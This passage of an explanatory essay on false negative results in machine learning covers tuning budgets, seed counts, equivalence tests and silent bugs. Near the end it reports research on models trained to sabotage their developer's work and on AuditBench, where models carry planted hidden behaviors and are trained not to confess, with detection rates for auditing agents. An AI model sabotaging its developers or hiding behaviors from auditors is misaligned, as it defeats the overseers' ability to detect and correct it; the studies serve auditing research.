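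The required number of groups grows with the square root of the demon's budget, so a demon with a hundred times the budget requires only ten times as many groups. But the number grows exponentially with γ. With K = 20, raising γ from 0.1 to 1 multiplies it by about 8,000. The defense is therefore practical only if people already roughly agree on where to search, which they did not for Adam's ε.

They tested a looser version of the rule on the same task, with 200 random trials for each of three optimizers. They drew small samples from these trials 10,000 times and took a majority verdict each time. About 79% of the verdicts were that SGD does not beat Adam. A researcher who requires 75% agreement would accept that conclusion, while one who requires 80% would draw no conclusion.

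The guarantee is that results will be consistent, not that they will be true. If every permitted search space leaves out the region where a method works, every group that runs the defended search will get the same false null. One remedy is to claim less. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* notes in an appendix that Wilson and colleagues might have avoided the reversal by limiting their claim to small values of ε.

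### Small batches and plain SGD

Several papers reported that small batches train language models badly and that plain SGD lags far behind Adam, which matched researchers' long-held belief that training needs large batches and a sophisticated optimizer. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi et al., 2025) attributes these negative results to incomplete tuning and a poor choice of batch sizes.

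A 2024 study, since rechecked, found that batches of 16 and 32 sequences do worse than batches of 128 and 256. Its experiments tuned the learning rate but kept β₂ at 0.95 throughout. This hyperparameter controls how quickly Adam forgets old gradients when it averages their squares. At 0.95, the weight of an old gradient halves about every 13.5 steps. That is roughly 6,900 sequences when each step uses 512, but fewer than 14 when each step uses one. Changing the batch size without adjusting β₂ therefore also changes how much data Adam averages over.

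Marek and colleagues instead kept the memory at a fixed amount of data, which for a batch of one sequence means raising β₂ from 0.95 to about 0.9999. After reproducing the 2024 finding, they applied this rule with no other tuning. The batches of 16 and 32 then did as well as the larger ones, which clearly overturned the negative claim.

Their result for plain SGD is weaker. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters using SGD without momentum, one sequence at a time, and SGD matched AdamW. But they tried four learning rates for SGD and ran AdamW only at the settings published with GPT-3, because tuning every optimizer at that size would have taken too much compute. On a model with 124 million parameters, where they tuned the learning rate of each optimizer, SGD did slightly worse than AdamW. They refuted the belief that plain SGD cannot train language models competitively, but their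 claim that it matches AdamW at the larger size depends on a baseline they did not tune.

They also found that small batches work with a much wider range of settings. With one sequence per batch, a small model got close to its lowest loss at every learning rate they tried. For such a method p is large, so a short search would be enough to verify a failure.

### Claimed improvements that tuning removed

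In the cases so far, poor settings made a method look worse than it was. When the baseline is poorly tuned, the same mistake produces a false positive claim.

The LSTM finding that Herrmann and colleagues cite comes from Melis and colleagues. By 2017, papers had reported that several newer networks were better than the LSTM at predicting the next word of a text. Melis and colleagues used the same program to tune an LSTM and two of the newer networks, the recurrent highway network and NAS, which was designed by an automated search. The scores below are test perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, for models with 24 to 28 million parameters. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

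| Network | Published score | Score after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM ranked last in the published results but first after tuning. Melis and colleagues estimate that a gap of one point is statistically robust in this setting, so the LSTM's lead over NAS is real but small. The highway network improved much less than the LSTM, probably because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly during development. Tuning overturned the positive claim that the new networks were better and the implied negative claim that the LSTM was out of date.

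Tuning also removed the systematic advantage that improved versions of LoRA were claimed to have over plain LoRA. Lee and colleagues collected 64 papers on such versions and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. Only one paper tuned the learning rate, the batch size and the size of the added matrices together. When Lee and colleagues tuned plain LoRA and nine variants on a small language model, averaging three runs per setting, the best and worst of the ten differed by only 0.84 percentage points. Across their other models and tasks, the methods usually peaked within one or two points of one another.

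Published papers claimed that new optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that many of these papers had used an AdamW recipe from GPT-3 whose learning rate was much too low for small models. Correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, enough to account for an entire claimed speedup.

They then tuned eleven optimizers, including AdamW, in three phases:

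1. For each optimizer, they varied one hyperparameter at a time and kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until nothing helped any more. They repeated this for six combinations of model size and amount of data.
2. They identified the few hyperparameters whose best values shift with scale, and tuned only those in six larger settings.
3. They fitted curves to the best values and used them to predict settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

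Against the tuned baseline, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast. The speedup from the best ones, such as Muon, shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Tuning the baseline had reduced the claimed advantage but not eliminated it. The ranking was also sensitive to hyperparameters, since doubling the learning rate of one optimizer, Soap, from its best value erased its lead over another.

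The finding that the advantage shrinks with scale is itself partly negative, and others have challenged it on the same grounds. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives rules for how the learning rate and weight decay should change as a model grows. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimizers remained about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect scaling, the advantage quickly vanished. Small tuning errors matter so much in this field, according to the paper, because the loss falls so slowly with added compute that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in estimated compute.

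Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, and the prediction came within 0.003 of the best loss. But that search was for AdamW, the baseline, so it does not show that Muon's predicted settings were equally good. The two set-ups also differ in other ways, and Qiu and colleagues offer poor scaling of hyperparameters only as the likely main reason for the disagreement. A sequel, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), again found a gain of about 10% for Muon with ordinary weight decay at 1.2 billion parameters. A modified version of Muon gained 20–30% in the same setting, and its advantage grew with longer training, so whatever caused the shrinking gain did not limit every version of the method.

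### Whether endless tuning makes a method unfalsifiable

If a good setting can be ten orders of magnitude away from the default, defenders of a failed method can always ask for one more search, just as Weber's supporters could always question his critics' skill. The objection is even stronger for Adam, because perfectly tuned Adam can imitate momentum, so it can't do worse than momentum and no experiment could show otherwise. Choi and colleagues accept that this alone would be of little practical interest. Their experiments tested whether a practitioner with tens or hundreds of trials would find the good settings, and the answer could have been no.

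The solution is to state the tuning budget as part of the claim. Before the deciding experiment, the researcher writes down the search space, the number of trials and what will count as success. She gives both arms the same number of trials and limits her claim to that budget. Melis and colleagues proposed a similar approach for the whole field, with "leagues" in which models compete at fixed computing budgets. Herrmann and colleagues argue that most machine learning experiments are exploratory but presented as confirmatory, and they welcome early efforts at preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before seeing results. A rough exploratory search can show which ranges to cover, and a fixed search within those ranges can then test the claim.

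Cooper and colleagues recommend widening a search range until performance starts to get worse. This check doesn't work when a method fails at every setting, because there is no good performance to lose. For the learning rate, a researcher can look at how training fails instead. If training diverges at the top of the range and the model barely changes at the bottom, any rate that works probably lies in between.

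Suppose the researcher tries 59 random settings each for the new method and the baseline, and chooses the best of each on requests kept separate from her 200 test requests. If none of the new method's settings beats the tuned baseline, she can claim with 95% confidence that the method works in less than 5% of the space she sampled, at that scale and with that code. A critic can still object, but has to name a region she left out, which anyone can then test.

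Giving each method the same tuning budget is fairer than copying settings from one to the other, but it can still favor the older method. *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, an October 2026 benchmark of Muon against AdamW, gave each optimizer a fixed pool of candidate settings. With one setting drawn at random, Muon fell short of its best result by 13.66% on average and AdamW by 7.52%, so a budget of one trial each puts Muon, the newer optimizer, at a disadvantage. People have also had years to narrow the search ranges for an old baseline. If the baseline works in 20% of its search space and the new method in 4%, random search needs 14 trials for a 95% chance of finding a working setting for the baseline and 74 for the new method.

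The winner can therefore change with the budget, so it is most informative to report the expected best score for every number of trials. Tang and colleagues compared a simple network with an LSTM on sorting documents by topic, and found that the LSTM was harder to tune but better after some effort. They also showed that a popular way of estimating the expected best score gives values that are too low on average. In one simulation with 25 trials, the biased estimate was higher for the simple network even though the LSTM was better. They supply an unbiased formula that uses the same trials.

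A claim limited to a particular budget is often the one people need. If a method works in 1% of its search space, a team that can run only 20 trials has an 82% chance of never seeing it succeed. That team can soundly conclude that the method is not worth trying at its budget, even though it would be false to say that the method does not work.

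## Too few seeds: failing to detect an effect and showing it is absent

Even with good settings for both arms, the researcher's two runs could have tied by luck. Suppose the refusal counts from one recipe have a standard deviation across seeds, σ, of 6. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 6, or about 8.5.

Her new model refused one request fewer than the baseline. With that much noise, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about 18 fewer refusals to 16 more. (Intervals computed this way contain the true value in 95% of experiments.) The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but it also includes a gain of 12 refusals, which would be well worth having.

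### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) object to calling a medical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference. The word implies that the trial showed the treatments to be equally good, when usually the trial only failed to show a difference.

One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. If the difference they were looking for existed, they had a 5% chance of a significant result, which is no better than the rate of false alarms when there is no difference. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

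Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. Only five found a significant effect. The pooled results showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%, but doctors took a long time to recognize this because most of the individual trials had non-significant results.

The mistake is still common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost all on the basis of a non-significant test. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, estimates that around half of scientific papers misreport non-significant results this way.

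### How many runs it takes to detect an effect

Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. It depends on the size of the effect (δ), the spread between seeds (σ), the number of runs per arm (n) and the significance threshold. The usual target is 80% power with a 5% threshold, and the number of runs follows in three steps:

1. The difference between the two arms' averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).
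2. The result is significant if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.
3. The observed difference varies around δ. It will pass the threshold 80% of the time if δ lies 0.84 standard errors beyond it.

So δ has to equal (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n). Solving for n gives the number of runs per arm:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

To detect a gain of 12 refusals, which is 2σ, the researcher needs 2 × 7.84 / 4 = 3.9 runs per arm, or four in practice. With one run per arm, she had a 29% chance of detecting it, even if she had known σ in advance. So e, the probability that a run fails although the method works, was 0.71 from random variation alone, and her tie had a Bayes factor of only 0.95 / 0.71 = 1.3. At 80% power, the Bayes factor would have been 0.95 / 0.2 = 4.75. Reducing the risk of a miss from random variation to 2.5% would take about eight runs per arm.

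Four runs per arm are too few, however. The formula uses the normal distribution, which assumes that σ is known, but the researcher would have to estimate it from her eight scores. The correct threshold is then 2.45 standard errors instead of 1.96, and her true power is about 66%. Five runs per arm give 79% power, just below the target, and six give about 88%. For larger experiments the correction is negligible.

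Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. With four runs per arm, an observed difference has to be about 1.7σ to be significant, so if the true gain is 0.5σ, every significant estimate will be more than three times the true size. Anyone who plans a replication around the published figure will use far too few runs and probably report a false null. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites Card and colleagues (2020), who found both low power and exaggerated effects in comparisons on GLUE, a standard set of language tests.

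### Testing that an effect is too small to matter

More runs make a false null less likely, but a non-significant result still does not show that an effect is absent. No amount of data can show that a difference is exactly zero, but an experiment can show that it is smaller than some margin Δ. The natural choice for Δ is the smallest effect of interest.

Drug regulators met this problem when companies wanted to show that a generic drug reaches the bloodstream as well as the original. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, describes the standard practice of the time. A company tested for a difference, and if it found none and had an estimated power of at least 80%, it declared the drugs equivalent. Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, showed that a more precise study can fail this test when a less precise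 one passes. In his example, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. A company would declare the drugs equivalent if its study had a standard error of 6, but not if the standard error were 2, because the difference would then be significant.

Schuirmann favored an equivalence test made of two one-sided tests, and Lakens later adapted it for psychologists. It reverses the burden of proof by assuming that a difference large enough to matter exists and asking whether the data contradict this. The researcher would proceed as follows:

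1. Before seeing any results, she decides that a difference of less than 3 refusals in 200 would not matter. Her margin Δ is 3, or 0.5σ.
2. She assumes that the new method is worse by 3 refusals or more. She rejects this if the observed difference lies more than 1.645 standard errors above −3.
3. She assumes that the new method is better by 3 refusals or more. She rejects this if the observed difference lies more than 1.645 standard errors below +3.
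4. If she has rejected both assumptions, she concludes that any difference is smaller than 3. If not, she cannot claim equivalence.

Suppose she trains 69 models per arm and the new method averages half a refusal fewer than the baseline. The standard error is 6 × √(2/69), or 1.02. The observed difference is 2.5 standard errors above −3 and 3.4 below +3, so she rejects the null hypothesis in both tests. Equivalently, she could check that the 90% confidence interval, here −2.2 to +1.2, lies entirely between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error rate at one end.

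A result can also be statistically significant and still fall inside the margin. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, investigated why a simulated agent with a memory found objects in a small maze better than one without. A memoryless network of the same size did almost as well when given the time step as an input. Over 20 seeds, the agent with memory led this network by 3.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 6.0. The lead was statistically significant, but the whole interval lies far below 15 points, the minimum lead Reveron-Fonseca had set beforehand for concluding that memory mattered.

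### Four runs against 69

The number of runs for an equivalence test comes from the same kind of calculation. If the true difference is zero, both one-sided tests have to reject. For an 80% chance of that, each can fail at most 10% of the time, and the corresponding constant is 1.282. The formula is then:

n = 2(1.645 + 1.282)²σ²/Δ²

With a margin of 0.5σ, this gives 69 runs per arm. The exact calculation in Lakens's table gives 70, so the approximation is good at this size. The researcher would need 138 trained models to show that a difference is negligible, but only eight (or twelve, with the small-sample correction) to detect a large gain.

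| Difference | In refusals, if σ = 6 | Runs per arm to detect it | Runs per arm to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| σ | 6 | 16 | 18 |
| 0.5σ | 3 | 63 | 69 |
| 0.25σ | 1.5 | 251 | 275 |

Almost all of the extra runs are needed because the margin is narrow. In each row of the table, ruling out a difference takes only about 9% more runs than detecting it, before rounding. But halving the difference quadruples the runs needed, so a margin of 0.5σ takes about 16 times as many runs as a gain of 2σ. People usually design experiments around the large gain they hope for, so when they find no gain, they have only enough runs to rule out one of about that size.

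With fewer than about 22 runs per arm, the researcher could not pass the test at a margin of 0.5σ even if both arms had the same average, because the confidence interval would extend past the margin. The figure of 69 runs per arm assumes that the true difference is zero. If the new method really gains 0.25σ, which is inside the margin, she needs about 198 runs per arm for the same 80% chance of passing.

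She needs fewer runs if she claims less. If she wants to rule out only a worthwhile gain and does not care whether the method does harm, she can drop the test at the lower end, an option Lakens also describes. That reduces the number from 69 to about 50.

She could save far more by widening the margin, so she has to choose it before the experiment and defend it. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, suggest asking which result would change a decision, such as the smallest effect that would lead a laboratory to develop a compound into a drug. Lakens proposes that researchers who have no such threshold set the margin at the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This accurately reflects what the experiment could detect, but it makes the margin depend on the budget. A team that has the budget for five runs per arm would call two arms equivalent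 if they differed by less than 2σ, and readers might well care about a gain of 1.5σ.

### Bayesian alternatives

Some researchers prefer to measure how strongly the data favor "no effect" over a specific alternative. Halsey recommends two measures, a likelihood ratio, which is the simplest kind of Bayes factor and compares zero effect with one stated effect, and a full Bayes factor, which averages the alternative over a range of plausible effects. He cites a convention that treats a Bayes factor of 3 as moderate evidence for no effect and 10 as strong evidence. A value near 1 means the experiment is inconclusive.

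These methods still need more data when the margin is narrow. In one of Halsey's hypothetical examples, an observed difference of 0.2 favors no effect over an effect of 1 by a ratio of just 1.35. The same observation favors no effect over an effect of 2.3 by a ratio of 11, but this evidence looks stronger only because the alternative effect is larger.

If the two arms in the refusal experiment had identical averages and σ were known, the likelihood ratio favoring no effect over a gain of δ would be exp(nδ²/4σ²), where n is the number of runs per arm. A ratio of 10 would take 3 runs per arm for a gain of 2σ and 37 for a gain of 0.5σ. These numbers are lower than the earlier 4 and 69 because they assume a perfect tie and use a different standard of evidence. The number of runs still grows with the inverse square of the effect.

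A Bayes factor also depends on the range of effects that the analyst considered plausible beforehand. If that range extends to very large effects, almost any small observed difference can look like evidence for the null. The analyst therefore has to justify the range, just as the user of an equivalence test has to justify the margin.

### When sharing seeds saves runs

The formulas so far assume that the two arms' scores are independent. A researcher can instead run both arms on the same list of seeds and analyze the difference within each pair. If the arms' scores have a correlation of ρ across seeds, the variance of that difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so the number of pairs needed is the earlier number of runs per arm times (1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would cut the researcher's 69 runs per arm to about 35. A correlation of zero would leave the number unchanged, and a negative correlation would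 increase it.

Pairing works best when the arms have a lot in common. If both models start from the same parameters and see the same examples in the same order, and the new method changes training only a little, a seed that is lucky for one is likely to be lucky for the other.

Sharing seeds helped little in Reveron-Fonseca's comparison of an agent with memory (an LSTM) and a smaller memoryless network, which used 30 shared seeds. The two networks' success rates had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points between seeds. From his measurements, he calculates that detecting a gap of 20 points takes 3 paired seeds, a gap of 10 takes 11, and a gap of 5 takes 43. The unpaired formula gives 45 runs per arm for a gap of 5 points, so sharing seeds saved about 5% of the runs. One likely reason is that the two networks have different parameters, so the same seed does not give them the same starting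 point.

Two runs of a language-model agent that share the same randomness may also diverge quickly. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran one coding agent twice on the same task, with the model set to always choose the most probable next word. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The agent looked in different places in the two runs and fixed the bug in only one.

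Giving both arms the same test questions is a more dependable kind of pairing. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, differences in maze difficulty were the largest source of variation in the final scores. Because both agents faced the same 64 mazes, this variation canceled out of the comparison, and 21 seeds were enough to measure the gap on those mazes to within 5 points. Estimating the gap on new mazes with the same precision would take 178 seeds, and he recommends adding mazes instead.

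### How much results vary between runs

The number of seeds needed depends on the square of σ, so a planner has to estimate σ. Early warnings about variation between runs came from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error. Reveron-Fonseca credits Henderson and colleagues (2018) with showing that results in this field can change with the seed and implementation details. Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research*, repeat a 2021 recommendation by Bouthillier and colleagues to vary as many sources of randomness as possible, including data order and data splits. Changing only the seed for the starting parameters can make σ look too small.

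Boquet, Delisle and colleagues (2019), in *DECoVaC*, measured several sources of variation at once, using 9,000 runs of three image classifiers that learn new categories from a few examples. Seeds accounted for a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points in accuracy, and randomly drawn hyperparameters for 4.2. Variation that neither explained accounted for another 2.1. Seeds therefore matter little on some tasks, but an error bar based on seeds alone would still leave out most of the variation.

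Language-model agents' scores vary a lot between runs even when no one retrains the model. Bjarnason and colleagues tested coding agents in twelve configurations, running each ten times on a benchmark of 500 software problems. The gap between an agent's best and worst score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. By the equivalence formula, showing that a change to an agent moves its score by less than 1 point would take 39 runs of each version. At the study's average token use, those runs would use about 17 billion tokens.

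A few seeds can be enough if the effect is large. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two ways of training a language model, using three seeds for each. Their results differed by 7 to 12 times the spread between seeds, which was clearly significant on all four measures.

For smaller effects, three seeds are too few even to plan the next experiment. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), on training models to reason in Greek, estimates a spread of 4.4 points from three runs, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Detecting a gain of 5 points would take 13 runs per arm if the spread is 4.4, but 4 or 482 at the ends of the interval. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which measured how evenly speech models serve different groups, estimates that one of its measures, for accents, would need 94 seeds per configuration, "more than anyone will train". It based its spreads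 on six runs and warns that the resulting seed counts are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the number of seeds. Reveron-Fonseca also scored each run yes or no for whether the agent had learned the task. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in these verdicts would take 93 seeds, compared with 11 for the average success rate. When he tested the same trained agents again with fresh randomness, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. Reducing scores to "worked" or "did not work" discards information, and a researcher then needs more runs to make up for the loss.

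### A comparison that more seeds reversed

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that train on their own solutions to mathematics problems. In one method, STaR, the model keeps the solutions that reach the correct answer. In the other, it has no answer key and keeps the solutions that agree with its most common answer. For each method, the table shows how many problems the model lost the ability to solve for each one it gained, so a value above 1 is a net loss. The results are for three training seeds on the same 175 problems.

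| Seed | STaR | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.33 |

On the first seed, majority voting looked slightly less harmful than STaR. On the other two, it destroyed more than it created and did much worse than STaR. For the first seed, Xu and colleagues had also compared the methods on 1,163 problems, with 128 sampled answers per problem, and found no significant difference. That test measured the two trained models very precisely, but it compared only one training run of each method, and adding test questions can't show how the results vary between seeds.

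They do not claim the opposite ranking either. Combining the two later seeds gives a p-value of 0.0076, but they do not rely on it because three seeds are too few to support such pooling. They conclude only that the design of majority voting does not determine its outcome, since the same method with the same data and budget gave results both above and below 1.

Xu and colleagues also warn about the noise level against which people judge a result. They wanted to count the problems that a model could solve only after training, and they first compared an untrained model with itself. Of 25 problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts, it solved 7 when they tested it again, each with a single lucky answer. Requiring two correct answers, a natural fix, lowered the count to 0 of 25. By that standard, a model that had trained on its own majority votes and newly solved 1 of 21 problems had made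 a small but real gain.

But the zero was a single noisy measurement. The study evaluated the untrained model eleven times, giving 110 ordered before-and-after pairs. Across all of them, the untrained model "gained" 5.8% of the problems it had failed, even under the stricter rule. The trained model gained 1 in 21, or 4.8%, so there was no sign of a gain from training. Estimates from only four evaluations ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, and it took nine to get reliably within 2 percentage points of the 5.8% figure from all eleven. Underestimating this noise can lead readers to mistake it for a real effect, and overestimating it can hide a real effect.

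These extra evaluations cost nothing, because each arm of the study already included a test of the untrained model as its starting point. The additional training seeds cost $282, out of about $3,170 for the whole study.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether self-training made the model refuse harmful requests less often. A first test with 10 prompts showed a drop of 10 percentage points, which disappeared when they used 50. Three repeats of the larger test gave drops of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, and only the 11.5-point drop was significant. They report that any change is smaller than about eleven points, rather than claiming that self-training does not affect refusals.

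## Implementation errors and how positive controls expose them

More seeds do not help if the code is wrong. If a bug switched off the researcher's new method, she would still have an 80% chance of passing her equivalence test with 69 models per arm. She would then report that the method makes no difference, and her statistical analysis would be sound even though the method never ran.

### How a bug hides an effect

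A bug could produce a tie in the refusal experiment in at least four ways:

- The new component is never active. She misspells the name of a setting, and the program falls back on a default that leaves out the new training term.
- The program scales the effect away. It divides the new term by the number of tokens in the whole batch instead of the few tokens the term applies to, which makes the term a thousand times too small.
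- The labels are misaligned. She shuffles the training requests but not the answers that belong to them, so the model cannot learn which requests to refuse.
- The metric cannot register the change. Her scoring script counts only answers that begin with "I can't", and the new model begins its refusals with "That would be dangerous".

Widely used software contains bugs like these too. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, a popular toolkit for building neural networks, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs, which give wrong results without a crash or an error message. In one case, a small classifier had an accuracy of 50% before training, 100% after training, and 50% again after the user saved and reloaded it. A researcher who tested only reloaded models would have concluded that training does nothing.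 The loss was still zero after reloading, which contradicted the 50% accuracy, but she would have had to check both numbers to notice.

A metric can also hide an effect even when the code runs as intended. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work. They then ran an automated auditing agent on these and on two harmless versions. Individual transcripts contained clear sabotage by all three saboteurs, but two of the saboteurs scored no worse on average than the harmless versions. All five models occasionally misbehaved erratically, which probably obscured the clear cases in the average.

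### Why a null attracts less suspicion than a crash

A crash stops the program and usually points to the line at fault, but a silent bug produces a number that looks wrong only to someone who knows what it should have been. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains that no universal test can catch silent bugs because the correct output depends on the function, its inputs and the context, so each use needs its own test.

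Neural networks can also learn to work around a mistake. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2019) gives the example of someone who flips some of the training images left to right to add variety but forgets to flip the labels. A network can learn to detect the flipped images and flip its predictions to match. He warns that a misconfigured network will usually "train but silently work a bit worse".

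A method with a bug in its implementation can behave like a mediocre method. If the bug disables the method altogether, the score is the same as the baseline's, which the researcher has seen before and has no reason to doubt.

People tend to stop debugging when a result matches what they expected. A researcher who believes in her method will look for bugs if it only ties with the baseline, and stop at the first version that wins. She is unlikely to search the baseline's code as hard. If she is testing a rival's method, she may accept the tie at once. A surprising success, such as 190 refusals out of 200, will make her check for leaked test data. Bugs are therefore most likely to remain in results that nobody found surprising. The size of this bias is hard to estimate, but a 2021 study of bugs contains a clear example.

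### Looking for bugs in the scores

Rivera-Landos, Khomh and Nikanjam (2021), in *The Challenge of Reproducible ML*, tried to measure how much bugs in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, affect trained models. They collected 737 bugs from its release notes, of which 439 were silent, and selected 115 that seemed likely to affect training. They managed to build the software from just before and just after the fix for 49 of these, and completed the comparison between the two versions for 18.

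For each of the 18 bugs, they trained the same image classifier about 50 times on the buggy version and 50 times on the corrected one, using the same seed throughout. They compared accuracy and three related scores. Only one bug showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about one in 18 comparisons at a 5% threshold. The fix for that bug changed LSTM code that the classifier did not use, so they set it aside as an outlier.

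The comparison could detect small shifts. The scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so by the earlier power formula, 50 runs per version give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of roughly 0.17 points. For three other bugs, a cloud failure destroyed the saved seeds, so the two versions ran with different seeds. Their results differed significantly, which suggests that the test could detect even the effect of changing seeds.

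But Rivera-Landos and colleagues could not confirm that the buggy code ever ran during training, which they call the study's most important concern. PyTorch can do the same calculation through several libraries, and their build may have bypassed the faulty one. The 17 nulls could mean that such bugs rarely matter or that most of the bugs never took effect. The researchers traced the one positive result to its code and dismissed it, but they had no comparable check for the nulls.

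On either reading, final scores are a poor way to detect bugs. If 50 runs per version cannot distinguish buggy code from corrected code, nobody will spot the bug from a table of results. The Keras collection does not contradict this, because it contains only bugs that users had noticed and reported.

### Four positive controls

A positive control tests a case where the effect is known to be present, like the pulses that Weber's critics fed into their detectors. *TTrace* (2025) presents a tool for finding silent bugs in the code that trains large models. As a positive control, its developers reproduced 11 bugs that engineers had already found, and the tool caught them all. It then found three new bugs in current software. A control tests only the part of an experiment that the known effect passes through, so the researcher needs several.

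The quickest control, training on a single batch of examples, takes minutes, and TU Berlin's *Common Debugging Patterns* recommends doing it before any full run. A working network can memorize the batch, so its loss should fall to about zero. If it doesn't, something basic is wrong, such as a loss function that doesn't suit the task. Passing does little to rule out the four bugs above, because the network can memorize the batch without the new component or with misaligned labels. The researcher can make the check stricter by training on the new term alone, because the network has nothing to learn if that term is missing.

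She can also confirm that the method changes the internal quantity it is meant to. She sets the hardware to give repeatable results, starts both arms from the same seed, and compares their parameters after one step. If the parameters are identical to the last digit, the method is switched off. If they differ, she measures how much of the update comes from the new term, which would expose a term that is a thousand times too small. This check doesn't show that the change is correct, because a term computed from misaligned labels also changes the parameters.

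Reproducing a published success in the same code tests the data handling, the training loop and the scoring together. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) mentions a subtle bug in a language model's training that only such a comparison exposed. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the team had split the model across processors and accidentally given each the same random seed. The model kept learning but did worse than it should have. *What training a world-class LLM looks like* adds that the team caught the bug by rigorously comparing the model's progress with a reference, after training on a trillion tokens, and had to start again.

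Failing to reproduce a published success is harder to interpret. In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Edward Raff describes trying to implement 255 papers without their authors' code and succeeding with 162. For 50 papers, he emailed the authors questions. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only 1 of the other 24. Authors who reply may also write better papers, but many of his failures probably came from missing details rather than false results.

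Finally, the researcher can plant an effect of known size. She replaces 12 harmful answers in the baseline's saved output with refusals and reruns her scoring script. The count should rise from 143 to 155. This tests only the scoring, and only for the wording she pasted in, so she should use refusals that the new model wrote. To test training as well, she can do a throwaway run with refusals of some test requests added to the training data, and check that the model learns them.

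The table shows which bugs the standard version of each control would expose in her experiment, if the published success uses the same data and scoring code.

| Bug | Memorize one batch | Inspect the first update | Reproduce a success | Plant refusals in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong loss function | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| New component never active | No | Yes | No | No |
| Effect scaled away | No | Yes | No | No |
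| Misaligned labels | No | No | Yes | No |
| Metric cannot register the change | No | No | Partly | Yes |

### What it is worth when a detector finds nothing

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a model has a hidden behavior, such as favoring one country's interests in policy discussions. It runs a detector, which finds nothing. To learn how strongly this null result suggests the behavior is absent, the laboratory trains other models to have the behavior and runs the detector on them. The share it flags is the detection rate, d. The laboratory also runs the detector on models without the behavior to get the false alarm rate, f.

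The chance of missing a behavior that is present is e = 1 − d, so a null result has a Bayes factor of (1 − f) / (1 − d) in favor of the behavior being absent.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, to measure how often the behaviors are detected. They planted each behavior by training the model on either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behavior. Averaged over the investigator's tools, the guesses included the right answer in 51.3% of runs for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. An earlier auditing agent from Anthropic uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviors.

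The table assumes a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Source of the detection rate | d | Bayes factor of a null | Belief that the behavior is absent, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, hardest models | 22.2% | 1.2 | 55% |
| AuditBench, easiest models | 51.3% | 2.0 | 66% |
| Anthropic's earlier agent | 70% | 3.2 | 76% |
| Hypothetical better detector | 90% | 9.5 | 90% |

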